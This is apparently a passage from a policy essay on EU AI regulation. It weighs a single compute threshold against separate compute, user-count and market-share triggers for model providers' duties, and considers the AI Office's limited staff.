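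However good the tests are, nobody runs them on a model that the filter misses. The small open-weight model was trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, and a compute threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a great many others. A regulator worried about bias would do better to filter models by number of users and then test their answers.

With separate triggers, each threshold has its own duties. The compute threshold could trigger security measures and tests for dangerous capabilities. The user threshold could trigger tests for bias and accuracy, and the market-share threshold could require providers to notify businesses before withdrawing the model.

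For the five models, separate triggers would impose five sets of duties (two for compute, two for users and one for market share), or six with DeepSeek-V3, which would add a third set for users. An "or" rule that applied all three sets to every model in the tier would impose nine, or twelve with DeepSeek-V3. Separate triggers would therefore roughly halve the burden while reaching the same models. They would also let the law place a duty on whoever can carry it out. For example, the makers of the larger of the 400 apps could test their apps' answers, instead of the model's developer, who doesn't know the apps exist.

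The disadvantage is complexity. The law would need three definitions, and the regulator would need three kinds of data and would face arguments about each. The provider of the widely deployed model would have to comply with all three sets of duties, which would probably overlap in part.

### One number, or duties that match the risk

With a single compute threshold, a developer can usually work out whether its model will cross the line before paying to train it. The regulator doesn't have to define a market, collect monthly figures from hundreds of companies or decide how many requests make someone a user.

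It also needs fewer people, and the AI Office has very few. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan. This may be the same team as the AI safety unit of about 40 people.

A user threshold would add a different kind of work. If 300 hosts sent a report every month, the Office would receive 3,600 reports a year. Software could add up most of them, but staff would have to find the hosts that didn't report and question the figures that looked wrong. Röttger and colleagues also warn that the regulator would need experts on wider social effects as well as on safety and security, which could strain its resources.

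These are good reasons to avoid a complicated scheme, but they don't show that one number is enough. The certainty of a single threshold is useful only if it identifies the right models, and the compute threshold misses three of the five. A single set of duties also saves little effort if providers have to work on the wrong risk. Testing the internal model for political bias wouldn't protect voters, because they don't use it, and the small open model's weights don't need guarding against theft, because anyone can already download them.

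The staffing argument is also weaker for a user threshold than for a compute threshold. Under the Digital Services Act, companies pay outside auditors, so officials have to read audits but not conduct them. Testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon is harder to leave to an auditor the company chooses, because a mistake could be catastrophic and the regulator may need to see secret information.

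The AI Office could therefore reasonably spend most of its own time on models it identifies through compute or capability tests, where a late warning does the most harm. A user threshold could trigger a narrower duty for services, such as publishing tests of their answers about elections and health, with outside auditors doing most of the checking. Market share seems more useful as evidence in individual cases than as a trigger, because the data would be so hard to collect.

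Even this division would leave few people to spare. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Teams of four in nine laboratories would take all 36 people.
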